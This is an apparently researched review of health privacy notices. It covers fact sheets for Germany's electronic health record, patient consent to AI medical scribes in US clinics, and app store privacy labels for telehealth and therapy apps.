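The researchers also excluded anyone who had ever had one of the four diseases, because people with a stigmatised illness handle information about it differently from people without one. That made the groups easier to compare, but it removed the patients the fact sheet is meant to help. A person living with HIV may be harder to reassure than a healthy volunteer because a colleague or relative has reacted badly to the diagnosis. Or she may need no reassurance because she knows from experience how much her doctors need the information. The trial cannot show which is more common.

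The participants were also young and well educated, with an average age of 32. Older participants uploaded less often, with each additional year of age multiplying the odds of uploading by 0.965. If this trend held across a 30-year age difference, the older person's odds would be about a third of the younger person's. Many people with long medical records are much older than these volunteers, and the researchers did not report whether the fact sheet worked equally well at every age.

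### Felt risk or shared interests

In other fields, similar notices have had little or no effect. Von Kalckreuth and Feufel discuss an experiment by Karwatzki and colleagues (2017) in which privacy information did not change people's intention to disclose data to an event-finding app. Betzing and colleagues (2020) found that clearer privacy information did not affect whether users of a shopping assistant gave it access to their location.

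Von Kalckreuth and Feufel argue that a notice matters only when people perceive a serious risk, and that they perceived little in these cases. Their own trial supports this, since the sheet made no difference to whether people uploaded reports of a broken wrist or arthritis. But about 93% of people uploaded those reports without the sheet, so it could have added at most about seven percentage points. A better test would use a low-risk disclosure that many people refuse for some other reason, such as the effort involved.

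This view is harder to reconcile with an online shopping study they cite, in which Tsai and colleagues (2011) found that displaying privacy information affected what people bought. Perhaps those shoppers felt a risk too, but then a situation can't be considered low-risk just because it isn't medical.

In the framing paper, von Kalckreuth and Feufel had offered a different explanation. Companies that run shops, social networks and booking sites have a commercial interest in users' data, and people can understand what a company does with their data and still object. The fact sheet, by contrast, described data that would be used for the patient's own care and that the patient would control.

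The two explanations lead to different predictions about a commercial AI therapy app that shares users' conversations with advertisers. If the effect of a clear notice depends on how much risk users feel, the notice should make them disclose more, because they have a lot at stake. If the effect depends on whether users agree with the practice, the same notice should have no effect or put them off. The Berlin experiments cannot test this difference, because every fact sheet described a practice that most patients would welcome.

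The privacy calculus suggests that high stakes make people more responsive to information, but whether their concern rises or falls depends on what they learn. This would also fit the finding that fewer patients consented to AI scribes when they received fuller information.

Adjerid and colleagues (2013), in *Sleights of Privacy*, studied notices on a social network. According to von Kalckreuth and Feufel, disclosure depended on the level of data protection described in the notice and on how soon before the decision people saw it. In the Berlin experiments, people always saw the fact sheet during the upload. A patient who reads the sheet when she installs the app may have forgotten it by the time she receives a difficult diagnosis. The results support showing a notice at the moment of decision, which companies don't usually do with privacy policies.

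### The real record

When the experiments took place, the researchers considered the record very secure, writing in the framing paper that it met the highest possible standards of security and privacy, higher than those of most online banking. Their source was a web page titled "sicherer geht nicht" (roughly "it doesn't get any safer") about the German health system's data network.

In December 2024, seven months after the trial ended, the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, hosted a talk on the record's security. The talk's title quoted the claim that nobody had ever been able to hack the record, and added that it was now coming "for everyone". Gematik, the national agency responsible for the record, published a response on 27 December. In their 2026 article, von Kalckreuth and Feufel no longer call the record's standards the highest possible. They write that reported security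 issues had intensified people's concerns and that these issues were resolved during the rollout.

A fact sheet can describe the intended protections correctly and still leave people too confident, because it can't include flaws that haven't been discovered. Once a flaw is public, whoever writes the sheet has to decide whether to mention it. None of the three experiments included a sheet that mentioned a past security problem. Such a sheet might reduce uploads, or it might make the rest of the text more believable. It would be more useful than the version in the trial for patients who want to judge the risk for themselves.

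The way reports enter the record has also changed. About 90% of people in Germany have statutory health insurance, and in January 2025 they automatically received an account unless they opted out. Doctors and hospitals have had to use the system since October 2025. Von Kalckreuth and Feufel's *Privacy Fact Sheets mitigate Disease-related Privacy Concerns and Facilitate Equal Access* (2024), an earlier version of the trial report, says that doctors can add data without explicit consent unless the patient objects.

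In the mock-up, a report stayed out of the record unless the participant chose to upload it. In the real system, a doctor may add it unless the patient acts to prevent this. This difference could reverse the effect of a sentence such as "you can control all of your data" on sharing. The sentence encouraged volunteers to upload an HIV report, but it might remind a real patient that she can keep one out. If she understands the consequences for her treatment, the sentence would have helped her make an informed choice, even though fewer reports would be shared.

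The number of accounts or opt-outs would not show whether explanations had reassured anyone. Even people who have never heard of the record have accounts, and worried people may keep theirs because opting out takes effort or because they fear their doctors will miss something important. Active use is a better sign of interest, but a patient might open the app mainly to hide diagnoses. Von Kalckreuth and Feufel suggest working with health insurers to study uploads in the real app. An insurer could show the fact sheet to a random half of its members, record which reports members in both halves added, hid and deleted, and ask them all how worried they were and what they believed about access to their data.

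## Asking patients to consent to an AI scribe

The Berlin fact sheets made people more willing to upload sensitive reports, but they described a record that the patient controls. An ambient AI scribe, software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note from the audio, usually also involves an outside company. For *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients of NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. Of these patients, 84 (82%) consented to a scribe when given basic information about it, but only 57 (55%) did when given details of its AI features, data storage and the companies involved.

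The study could not establish what caused the drop, but the patients' other answers suggest that many objected to the facts themselves, above all to a company having their data.

### What a scribe records and where the audio goes

A doctor starts the scribe on a phone or tablet, and it records the whole conversation. Software turns the speech into text and drafts a note, which the doctor corrects and adds to the patient's record. The recording also keeps details that a doctor writing notes by hand would leave out, such as a joke about drinking or a remark by the patient's husband.

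The audio often goes to the company that makes the scribe. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) reports that people at an outside company typically reviewed the recordings and notes in early versions, but newer versions skip this step. The scribe's maker is probably a "business associate" of the hospital under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, which restricts what it can do with identifiable health information. HIPAA does not cover data stripped of identifying details, but Gerke and Simon warn that re-identifying such data is relatively easy.

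Storage time for recordings varies even between customers of the same company. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, uses a scribe made by Abridge. Kaiser told reporters that it stores recordings for no more than 14 days and does not use the data to train AI models, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, by Harvey, Morita and colleagues, reports that Abridge kept recordings and transcripts for 30 days at a Hawaiian medical group. The product team told one NYU doctor that storage would last up to a year and that the team would study transcripts to improve the technology. "That didn't make me comfortable," the doctor said.

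A doctor therefore needs more than a general knowledge of AI scribes to explain accurately how patient data is handled. She has to know what her employer agreed with the company, but many of the NYU clinicians were unsure how the company stored or secured the data.

### The NYU Langone survey

Lawrence and colleagues studied a pilot of an AI scribe in 2024. They watched 18 clinicians use the scribe and interviewed them afterwards. They recruited the 103 patients separately, through the commercial research app Dscout, and paid them $30 each for an hour-long survey. All the patients reported that a clinician had used a scribe at one of their visits.

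The brief wording gave basic information about the technology, and the expanded wording also covered the AI features, data storage and corporate involvement. Lawrence and colleagues write that patients "consented", but the patients were probably answering a survey question rather than making a decision in an exam room. They present the two texts as sample consent language, and their survey included hypothetical consent scenarios. Both percentages are also shares of all 103 patients, which suggests that everyone judged both texts.

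If so, at least 27 of the 84 people who accepted the brief version, about one in three, refused the expanded one. Chance is a poor explanation for a shift this large. Even if all 19 people who refused the brief version had accepted the expanded one, 46 others would have switched from accepting to refusing.

Other explanations are harder to exclude because the researchers did not randomly assign patients to one wording or the other. Someone who reads a short text and then a longer one may guess that the additions are supposed to matter and change their answer because of it. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot identify causes. They also added several facts at once, so we can't tell from the totals which one discouraged people.

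The sample was also unusual. The patients' average age was 37, all spoke English, about 82% had a college degree, and nearly half had a household income of at least $100,000. People who sign up to a research app may be more relaxed about sharing information than other patients. If so, the expanded wording might put off even more people in an ordinary clinic.

### Objectionable facts or suspicion

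Of the 103 patients, 61 (59%) did not want the scribe's vendor to have their data. That is more than the 46 who refused the expanded version, so every refusal could have been due to this objection. One patient was "pretty uncomfortable with a for-profit AI company having access" to audio of visits. Another was happy for the doctor to try new technology as long as nobody sold personal data.

Some patients worried about being recorded at all, whoever held the recording. Most (63%) said they would behave no differently at a routine physical examination, but 35% said they would censor what they said about mental health, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illicit activity. More than three quarters wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks.

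Part of the drop may reflect discomfort with software influencing care rather than concern about privacy. Patients were much more comfortable with AI writing routine notes (63%) than with AI supporting treatment plans (43%) or diagnosis (30%). Some may have refused because the description of AI features made the scribe sound like more than a note-taker.

The rival explanation is privacy salience, meaning that a text about storage and companies keeps privacy on a patient's mind and might make her wary even if every fact in it were harmless. One NYU doctor said some patients asked why their consent was necessary. "The asking in itself causes suspicion," the doctor said. Suspicion at being asked can't explain the gap between the two versions, because both asked for consent, but a longer text might add to it.

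Earlier experiments make this plausible. Leslie John, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein reported in 2011 that people admitted to more sensitive behaviour on an amateurish-looking website than on a professional-looking one, although the amateurish site was unlikely to be safer. The difference shrank when the researchers first prompted people to think about privacy. Formal privacy notices also put off shoppers in experiments by Brough and colleagues. However, the privacy prompt in *Are You Willing to Self-Disclose for Science?* had no effect.

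The facts probably explain more of the drop than salience does, because most patients said they objected to one of them. Researchers could test this with an equally long text about a scribe that keeps all audio on the hospital's own computers.

If the facts put patients off, the lower consent rate reflects what they want. At least 42 of the 103 accepted the brief version even though they did not want the vendor to have their data, so in practice it could have led them to agree to something they opposed. If salience put patients off, some may have refused a useful service because the text made it sound more dangerous than it was. Lawrence and colleagues did not report whether patients understood either version, so the lower rate does not prove better judgement.

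At least 15 people who received the fuller information consented to the scribe even though they objected to the vendor having their data. They may have decided that the benefit of a more attentive doctor outweighed their objection, as the privacy calculus would predict.

### What patients think before they hear the details

Other surveys found fewer privacy objections, but they also gave patients less information. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, by Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues, surveyed primary care patients at the University of California, Davis, in early 2024, before the university introduced a scribe. Of the 9,171 patients emailed, 1,893 completed the survey. Asked how a scribe would affect their visits, 48% expected a positive effect, 33% were neutral and 19% expected a negative effect.

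Patients could also describe their concerns in their own words. About 39% of these comments were about the accuracy of the notes, and only 15% about privacy and security. But the survey's introduction described a tool "that looks similar to a cell phone" and creates notes for the doctor to review. It did not mention an outside company or where the audio would go. Some patients thought of hackers anyway, but they were unlikely to object to a vendor they hadn't been told about.

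Age may also explain part of the contrast with New York, since 87% of the Davis respondents were over 50. Among the 64 respondents aged 18 to 30, 31% expected a negative effect, compared with 18% of older respondents. The Davis researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from such comparisons because the respondents were not representative of the clinics' patients.

Leiserowitz and colleagues conclude that most patients would accept a scribe "if introduced with appropriate education" and a request for permission. They cite the 81.6% who consented to the brief version in New York, but not the 55.3% who consented to the expanded one. The difference between these rates suggests that acceptance depends on what the education contains.

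A smaller British survey found that patients differ on whether they want to be told about an AI scribe. Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026), in *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, analysed answers from 54 people in the waiting room of a fracture clinic in Watford. Of these, 28 wanted the clinic to tell them if it used a scribe, 13 did not mind and 13 preferred not to be told. About half were likely to opt in and a quarter were unlikely to. Patients who had already heard of the technology were no more or less willing to opt in, although a sample this small could only have revealed a large difference.

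When asked what would make them more comfortable, 23 patients chose "data protection assurances", 16 an explanation by clinic staff and 10 a clear consent process. Patients may have understood "assurances" to mean real safeguards, such as a ban on selling the audio. But a clinic could take the result as a reason to tell patients that their data is safe and leave out the details that bothered people in New York.

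Lawrence and colleagues cite an earlier study, a 2024 online experiment by Park, in which patients strongly supported informed consent for AI tools that help with diagnosis. People can want a hospital to ask for their consent and still be less likely to give it once the hospital explains what they are agreeing to.

### Why so few patients refuse at Kaiser

Fewer than 0.5% of patients at Kaiser Permanente in California refused a scribe when clinics used standard notification, such as signs or a spoken explanation, according to a report by Tierney and others cited by Lawrence and colleagues. The report covers more than 2.5 million uses. In New York, even the brief wording deterred 18% of patients.

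Kaiser's figure comes from real visits, so it is better evidence of what patients do. Many patients probably have no objection to a scribe. Patients in New York also said they trusted their doctors, and several liked the idea of their doctor looking at them instead of a screen. But a patient who is worried about a scribe can have several reasons for not refusing it.

The clinician who asks for consent may not know the facts that would worry a patient. In an article in The Markup, mental health staff at Kaiser said that the consent process did not cover how long or where Kaiser stored recordings, or who had access. They said they could not tell patients because Kaiser had not told them. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser social worker in Oakland, recalled management's answer as "We are compliant. That's it." That assurance gave her nothing to tell a patient who asked where the audio went.

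A patient may also find it hard to say no. Marcucci-Morris says staff often tell patients that the scribe reduces burnout and gives doctors more time with their families, which makes patients feel guilty about declining. Ligia Pacheco, another Kaiser social worker, said that at her own appointment the doctor announced the recording without asking permission. She refused, sensed that the doctor was uncomfortable, and later changed doctors. Marcucci-Morris is a union steward and bargains with Kaiser, so she is not neutral, but doctors elsewhere have noticed the same pressure, including one in the New York study who asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?"

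Kaiser says that clinicians must obtain consent and that "no one is recorded without their knowledge and consent".

Clinicians can also lower the refusal rate by choosing whom to ask. Some in New York relied on a "gut feeling" to identify "the patients who won't like it" and did not use the scribe with them, so those patients would not be counted as refusals. Some health systems do not count refusals. The Hawaiian group required verbal consent, but Harvey and colleagues did not record how many patients refused during a pilot that produced more than 25,000 notes.

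Patients who are worried about an AI scribe can agree to the recording and then tell the doctor less. Gerke and Simon discuss a fictional patient who wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing new symptoms. The patient has already declined the scribe on a form, but a medical assistant says that "most patients consent" and the doctor says she relies on the technology. The patient gives in, and when the doctor asks about any other concerns, says there are none instead of asking about the drugs.

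A hospital would count this visit as successful consent, but the doctor would have learned less than if she had taken notes by hand. The case is invented, but about half of the New York patients said they would censor themselves about illicit activity. To find out whether a scribe worries its patients, a hospital would have to count refusals and also ask patients what they held back.

### Lawsuits over missing explanations

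Since 2025, patients have sued several US health systems over AI scribes. Their claims are allegations, but they show what some patients think a hospital should have disclosed.

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego after reading the notes from a July 2025 appointment. He claims nobody told him it was being recorded (De Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). He also alleges that Abridge's software automatically added a statement to patients' charts saying they had been told about the recording and had consented. If he is right, Sharp's records would show that nearly all patients consented, even though nobody had asked them. Sharp declined to comment.

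Three patients filed a similar case against Sutter Health and MemorialCare in April 2026. Their lawyers argue in Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that the health systems gave no clear notice that an AI platform would record the visits or that the audio would leave the clinic. They also allege that people outside the hospitals may have had access to recordings for fixing problems or improving the AI model.

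A lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio is partly about how much parents knew. According to Van Alstin, in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, the plaintiffs say that Abridge used patient conversations to improve its products and that the hospital sometimes asked for consent without mentioning this. The hospital "strongly" disputes the allegations. Another proposed class action, in Pennsylvania, is based on the state's wiretapping law, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*.

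Gail Raphael, a patient in Washington State, complained instead that she could not get the recording of her telehealth visit. Her doctor had withdrawn from her care at the end of the visit, and she asked a court to order the clinic to hand over the audio. In August 2026 the judge ruled that the recording served an "administrative purpose", so state law gave her no right to it (Henry, *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*). The American Medical Association had supported the clinic's position, comparing the audio to a doctor's dictation or handwritten notes.

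After the ruling, a full explanation in Washington might also need to say whether patients can have a copy of the recording. A patient who hears that a clinic will record her visit could easily assume that she can. One New York patient said that a recording of private problems would feel like a violation unless it was possible to filter or delete the conversations.

### What the law makes doctors say

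Gerke and Simon think US law on informed consent probably does not require doctors to mention an AI scribe, because taking notes is not a treatment. Laws on recording conversations can be stricter, and permission to use a recording for one purpose may not cover another. Gerke and Simon cite a chiropractor whose patients had signed forms letting him record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to sell long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the federal wiretap law.

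In California, recording a confidential conversation requires the consent of everyone in it. CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026) advises doctors to get consent from all participants at every telehealth visit. Spoken consent is enough, and the guide recommends explaining the tool in plain language and letting patients opt out without penalty.

States have begun to write rules for AI scribes, and they differ on whether patients have a choice. Maine passed a law in April 2026 that requires mental health professionals to get consent before using an AI recording tool, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Rhode Island requires clinicians to disclose the scribe and let patients opt out. JUCM's *States Adopt Varied AI Scribe Laws* calls this the first state law aimed at scribes.

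Louisiana's lawmakers considered requiring patients' consent but settled on disclosure. As introduced, Berault's *House Bill No. 475* (2026) would have required clinicians to obtain verbal consent before recording. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters* explains that if a patient declined, clinicians would have had to continue without AI transcription. Since August 2026, the final law has required clinicians only to tell patients aloud that they are using a recording tool, according to another law firm, Phelps Dunbar.

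A doctor could apparently meet that requirement with a sentence much like the brief wording in New York. Patients would know about the recording but might not learn that a company receives the audio, which most of the New York patients opposed.

### Asking twice

Lawrence and colleagues propose splitting consent into two steps. The hospital would send an explanation before the visit, perhaps through its patient website, covering privacy, security, the vendor's role and how to withdraw. The clinician would then confirm the patient's decision just before recording starts. The hospital would use the scribe only with patients who opted in, and might let them accept it for routine visits but not for mental health assessments.

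The proposal fits what patients say about timing. In the Davis survey, 43% wanted to hear about the scribe when they made the appointment, and 32% on arrival in the exam room. In Watford, the most popular choice was to give consent every time a clinician used the tool. An early message would also let patients read about data storage and the vendor without taking time from the appointment, and refuse without telling the doctor in person.

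Nobody in the New York study tried the two-step process, so its effect on concern is unknown. The survey suggests that more patients would refuse if they read the first message carefully. But one doctor said that when forms are sent in advance, "people sometimes just agree without reading". The hospital could then prove that it had explained everything even though its patients had learned nothing.

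## Short privacy labels and notices in telehealth and therapy apps

People choosing a therapy app usually have only its app store page to go on, where a short label summarises what the app does with personal data. Frik, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Bite-Size Data Safety Details a Healthy Diet*, showed such labels to 855 people in the United States. Afterwards, most felt more confident that they understood the app's data practices, but more people lowered their opinion of its privacy protection than raised it. Their beliefs became more accurate on some points and less accurate on others.

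### What a label shows and who writes it

Researchers took up the idea of a "nutrition label" for privacy after a 2009 study by Patrick Kelley and colleagues. Apple added privacy labels to its App Store in 2020, and Google added them to its Play Store in 2022. Google's version, the Data Safety section, sorts data into 14 categories, such as location, messages, and health and fitness. It lists which of these each app collects, which it shares with third parties, and why, along with some of the app's security practices.

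The app's developer fills in the privacy label. Google does not systematically check the answers (Khatun and Bello, 2026, *Disclosure Divergence*). In earlier interviews that Frik and colleagues cite, some people thought the app store had written the labels, which may lead them to trust the labels too much.

A label also leaves out much of what a full data-practice explanation contains. The migraine app's label could show that the company collects health information for "app functionality", but it would not show that the diary stays on a server in Dublin for two years or that support staff can read it. Google's label also does not name the companies that receive data.

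"Sharing" has a narrow meaning on these labels. Google lets developers leave out transfers to "service providers", companies that process data only on the developer's behalf. An app can therefore send data to an outside analytics firm and still display "No data shared with third parties". A firm that combines data from many apps to build advertising profiles does not qualify, but Google relies on developers to apply this rule. An AI company that generates a therapy app's replies could probably qualify as a service provider if it used the conversations for nothing else.

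### The two surveys

Frik and colleagues recruited American Android users through Prolific in May 2024. In the first survey, each of the 855 participants read the store description of one of ten telehealth apps. Five apps came from healthcare providers and five from independent developers, including one for couples therapy and one for counselling teenagers.

Participants rated how likely they were to download the app and how well they thought it protected privacy. They then answered questions about what data it collected, who received the data, for what purpose, how long the company kept it and which laws applied, and rated how confident they were that they understood all this. Then they read the app's full label and answered the same questions again. They had to stay on each page for at least 90 seconds.

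The researchers could check some of the answers because another team had recorded the data these apps sent while testers searched for a doctor and started to book an appointment.

In the second survey, 401 other people answered questions about telehealth apps in general, mainly about the law. They saw no labels, so only the first survey can provide evidence of a label's effect.

Neither survey measured whether privacy concern or perceived risk changed. The first survey included a standard questionnaire on general privacy concern, but participants answered it only once, at the end. The closest substitute is their rating of how well the app protected privacy.

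Before seeing a label, participants mostly expected the app to handle data as a clinic would. Nearly all thought the app collected contact details (94%) and health information (89%), and that doctors and other care staff could see the data (91%). Only 40% expected the data to go to outside analytics companies, and 32% to advertisers.

### What changed after people read the label

| | Before the label | After the label |
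|---|---|---|
| App protects privacy well | 61% | 58% |
| App protects privacy poorly | 8% | 22% |
| Low confidence in understanding its data practices | 49% | 17% |
| High confidence | 21% | 45% |
| Likely to use the app | 35% | 32% |
| Unlikely to use the app | 46% | 51% |

The share of participants who thought the app protected privacy poorly almost tripled, while the share who thought it protected privacy well hardly fell, so many of those who became critical had probably been neutral before. These totals don't show that individual ratings of privacy protection fell for 30% of participants and rose for 21%.

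Willingness to use the app changed less. It fell for 18% and rose for 12%, so 70% gave the same answer twice. Many had reasons that a label could not affect. They doubted that the app would help them, already had a similar one, or preferred to see a doctor in person.

The label may not have caused all of these changes. Participants first rated the app's privacy before they reached the detailed questions, which mentioned advertisers, government entities and the sale of data. By the second rating, they had read those questions as well as the label. The questions alone could have made some people more suspicious, and no comparison group answered them twice without seeing a label.

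### What reassured people and what alarmed them

Among people whose opinion of the app's privacy improved, the most common reason was greater transparency (26%). Some mentioned specific details, such as who received the data (17%), what they used it for (15%) and which data the app collected (14%). Another 12% were reassured that the company was not selling data to third parties.

People whose opinion worsened objected to the data practices themselves. They cited excessive data collection (9%), sharing (8%) and purposes they disliked (7%), mainly advertising and marketing.

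Greater attention to privacy probably contributed too. Before reading the label, few people gave privacy as a reason for avoiding the app. Afterwards, 18% of those unlikely to use it mentioned how much data it collected, and 10% mentioned inadequate protection. Frik and colleagues suggest that the labels shifted people's attention from the app's usefulness to its privacy.

Oddly, details about recipients reassured people even though the label does not name any. A line such as "No data shared with third parties" may have been enough. If so, the service-provider exemption matters a great deal, because it lets apps that send data to other companies show that line.

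Participants also rated healthcare providers' apps higher for privacy, both before and after they read the label. When asked about telehealth apps in general, 57% expected better privacy protection from a provider's app and 11% expected it from an independent developer's.

### More confidence, mixed accuracy

Frik and colleagues compared participants' beliefs with the recorded traffic. The percentages below are the shares of people who missed a practice that the recordings had shown:

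| Practice people missed | Before the label | After the label |
|---|---|---|
| Collects data on how people use the app | 54% | 34% |
| Collects device information | 47% | 32% |
| Collects financial information | 33% | 21% |
| Collects insurance information | 14% | 23% |
| Collects health information | 10% | 17% |
| Outside advertisers or trackers receive data | 68% | 66% |
| Outside analytics companies receive data | 62% | 59% |

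The labels helped most with data that apps collect in the background, but they made people less accurate about information that users type in themselves. After reading the label, about one in six people wrongly thought that a telehealth app did not collect health information. Frik and colleagues suspect that some readers confused "collected" with "shared" and that some labels were incomplete.

The labels made no detectable difference to whether people expected an app to share their data with advertisers and analytics companies. About two thirds of people using an app that sent data to advertisers or trackers did not expect this, with or without the label.

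The scoring method may overstate how much the labels helped. It counted as errors only the practices that people missed, because the testers had stopped before paying or confirming an appointment and could not rule out further data collection. Someone who assumed that the app collected everything would therefore make no errors. The share who ticked "all of the above" for data types rose from 17% to 26%, so part of the improvement may reflect general suspicion rather than knowledge.

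The labels also raised the share, from 33% to 60%, of people who thought the company would keep data until the user asked for deletion. Fewer people expected it to keep data indefinitely, though the two policies have the same result for a user who never asks.

Many participants overestimated their legal protection. About 90% thought that the recipients they had in mind must comply with HIPAA, although it does not cover many independent apps. The researchers asked when HIPAA might not apply, and nobody suggested that it could depend on who provides the app. Before reading the label, 67% wrongly believed that the EU's data protection law applied to these American apps and users, and 71% believed this afterward.

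Respondents to the second survey were similarly optimistic. 41% thought an app needed extra permission to sell health data or share it with third-party companies, and 29% thought the law banned it altogether. Most people also expected apps to tell them when a privacy policy changed, and 70% expected to have to consent again, though no federal law explicitly requires either.

People who felt more confident in their understanding also tended to rate the app's privacy higher and to be more willing to use it. This correlation does not show that confidence made them more willing. A label that raises confidence more than accuracy can leave people more confident in a misunderstanding, and a company that measured only confidence would count such a label as a success.

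### Does a fuller notice earn more trust?

If labels leave out too much, one remedy is to add the missing facts. Testi and Gistri (2025), in *How Communicating about the Privacy Notice Impacts Trust*, tested this with an invented AI health app. They randomly assigned 180 Italian adults to read one of three notices, then measured trust in the company on a five-point scale:

| What the notice covered | Average trust |
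|---|---|
| Collection | 2.60 |
| Collection, storage and protection | 2.96 |
| Collection, storage, protection, use and sharing | 3.29 |

Trust was clearly higher with the fullest notice than with the shortest. The evidence for each step between them is weaker. The p-values were 0.033 for adding information about storage and protection and 0.048 for adding information about use and sharing, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons.

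People also found the longer notices clearer, so cutting text does not always make a notice easier to understand. A reader who learns only what an app collects still has to guess where the data goes. Testi and Gistri argue that clarity made the company seem more transparent, which raised trust. But they measured all three in the same questionnaire, so the order in which they developed is uncertain.

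The experiment did not measure privacy concern or willingness to share data, and it had no group without a notice. Even with the fullest version of the notice, trust was only slightly above the middle of the scale.

The result seems to contradict the New York survey on AI scribes, in which fewer patients consented when given the fuller description. The difference may lie in the facts disclosed, since most of the New York patients objected to one of them. The Italian paper does not reproduce its notices, so readers cannot check what they disclosed. If the section on data sharing described limits that readers welcomed, that could explain why it raised trust, and an equally full account of a bad practice might have lowered it. Researchers could test this by describing good and bad practices at equal length.

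### A privacy summary for a therapy chatbot

For the bachelor's thesis *Do Privacy Policies Matter?* at Delft University of Technology, Gautam (2025) built a voice-based mental health chatbot to test whether hearing a privacy summary makes people more willing to confide in it. Half the participants first heard a summary of the chatbot's privacy policy, and the others heard none. The summary was modelled on the policy of the therapy chatbot Woebot and included a promise never to sell personal data to advertisers.

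Participants rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to answer each of nine questions on topics such as relationships and work, but they did not tell the chatbot anything personal. Average willingness was 3.62 with the summary and 3.48 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The study was too small to rule out an effect of summaries. Gautam calculated that it needed 204 participants but had time to recruit only 26, all aged 16 to 25 and from personal networks. With groups of 13, the published averages are compatible with an effect between a fall of about 0.4 points and a rise of about 0.7.

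Everyone, including the comparison group, had signed a consent form promising that the data would be fully anonymous and untraceable. This may be why the comparison group still did well on a five-question quiz about data practices, averaging 3.8 correct answers against 4.2 for people who heard the summary. The sensitivity of the questions had a clearer effect on willingness, which averaged 3.14 for the most sensitive questions and 3.68 for the least sensitive.

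### Reasons for permission requests

An app usually has to ask before using a phone's camera, microphone or location, and the developer can often add a line explaining why. Research cited in *SCOPE* found that giving a reason can make users more likely to agree. Frik and colleagues recommend combining labels with these explanations, shown when the app needs the data. They cite earlier work on other types of app, which found that reasons tied to the situation increased trust and eased concern.

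Users can learn more from a specific reason for collecting data than from a vague one. Frik and colleagues contrast "Location data is used to match you with doctors in your area" with the label's usual "app functionality", which would fit almost any use of the data. Given the specific reason, a user can judge whether it makes sense and perhaps type in a postcode instead of sharing their location.

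Vague wording is a problem even when people read it. Among participants who still had low confidence after reading the label, 29% blamed unclear or vague wording and 29% blamed jargon. In earlier interviews with iPhone users, vague language made people trust the labels less. But a vague reason could still persuade someone who is in a hurry to see a doctor. Researchers could separate persuasion from understanding by comparing users given a specific reason, a vague one or none, and then asking them what they had allowed.

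A harmless permission request can also look suspicious if the app doesn't explain it. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) found that most permissions requested by the chatbot apps matched their functions. One app could plausibly have needed the camera for video consultations, but its privacy policy did not clearly explain this.

Other permission requests are harder to justify. *Bad Diagnosis* (Myers, De Carli and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of more than 10,000 Android health apps requested at least one permission that their store description did not support. One fitness tracker requested access to call logs and contacts. The researchers used a language model to predict which permissions each description justified, so a legitimate app with a thin description could count as overreaching. Such an app could add an honest sentence explaining why it needs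 the permission, but an app with no good reason to read call logs should stop requesting access to them.

Myers and colleagues also found no consent form in nearly 93% of the apps. They looked at the first screen after launch, so they would have missed forms that appeared later, for instance when a user created an account.

### Unread and misunderstood labels

Frik and colleagues' participants had to spend time on a fully expanded label, which real users can ignore. In the earlier interviews, many iPhone users did not know that Apple's labels existed, and in another study many people did not open the details. Labels therefore probably have smaller effects, both good and bad, in the app store than in the survey.

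Timing may be part of the problem. Frik and colleagues cite research in which people noticed and remembered privacy information better when they saw it after downloading an app. The Berlin fact sheets, which increased uploads, appeared when people were deciding whether to upload. People see an app store label earlier, when they may be ill and looking for the first available appointment.

People who read a label can still misunderstand it. The difference between collecting and sharing data is hard to guess from the words alone, and few readers could know about the exemption for service providers. Frik and colleagues recommend using icons to distinguish collection from sharing, and prominent warnings about unexpected recipients, such as advertisers. They also suggest replacing "health information" with specifics such as medication lists or therapy notes.

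### Inaccurate labels

Better wording cannot help if the developer's answers on the label are wrong. Khatun and Bello compared Google's labels with the privacy policies of 6,051 apps of all kinds, collected in August and September 2025, across 14 data categories. The label and the policy disagreed about data collection in 33% of cases and about sharing in 31%, and more than 90% of apps had at least one mismatch.

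When the label and privacy policy differed, the label usually disclosed less. For data sharing, the policy mentioned a category missing from the label in 26% of cases, while the label mentioned one missing from the policy in only 5%. Sleep trackers, fitness apps and wellness apps were among the 20 app types with the worst scores, which gave more weight to sensitive data. This ranking is rough because the researchers divided the apps into hundreds of types, many of which must have been small. Health and fitness data produced fewer mismatches than location or personal information.

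A label that doesn't match the app's privacy policy may still be accurate. Lawyers often write policies broadly to cover things a company might do one day, and the service-provider exemption allows a label to omit transfers that the policy mentions. When a policy said only that the company might share data, Khatun and Bello counted every category the company collected as shared, which could increase the number of apparent omissions. But among 3,111 apps without a usable privacy policy, about a quarter had labels that contradicted themselves by saying that the app shared data but collected none.

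Apple's privacy labels can also differ from apps' privacy policies. *Exploration of Reproductive Health Apps’ Data Privacy Policies* found that the label of the period tracker Flo did not match its policy, while the label of a rival app, Stardust, was a closer match.

Recording what an app sends is a stronger test than comparing two documents from the same company. When Frik and colleagues checked older labels for their ten apps, they found one that omitted financial information the app was collecting. The developer had corrected the label by the time of the survey.

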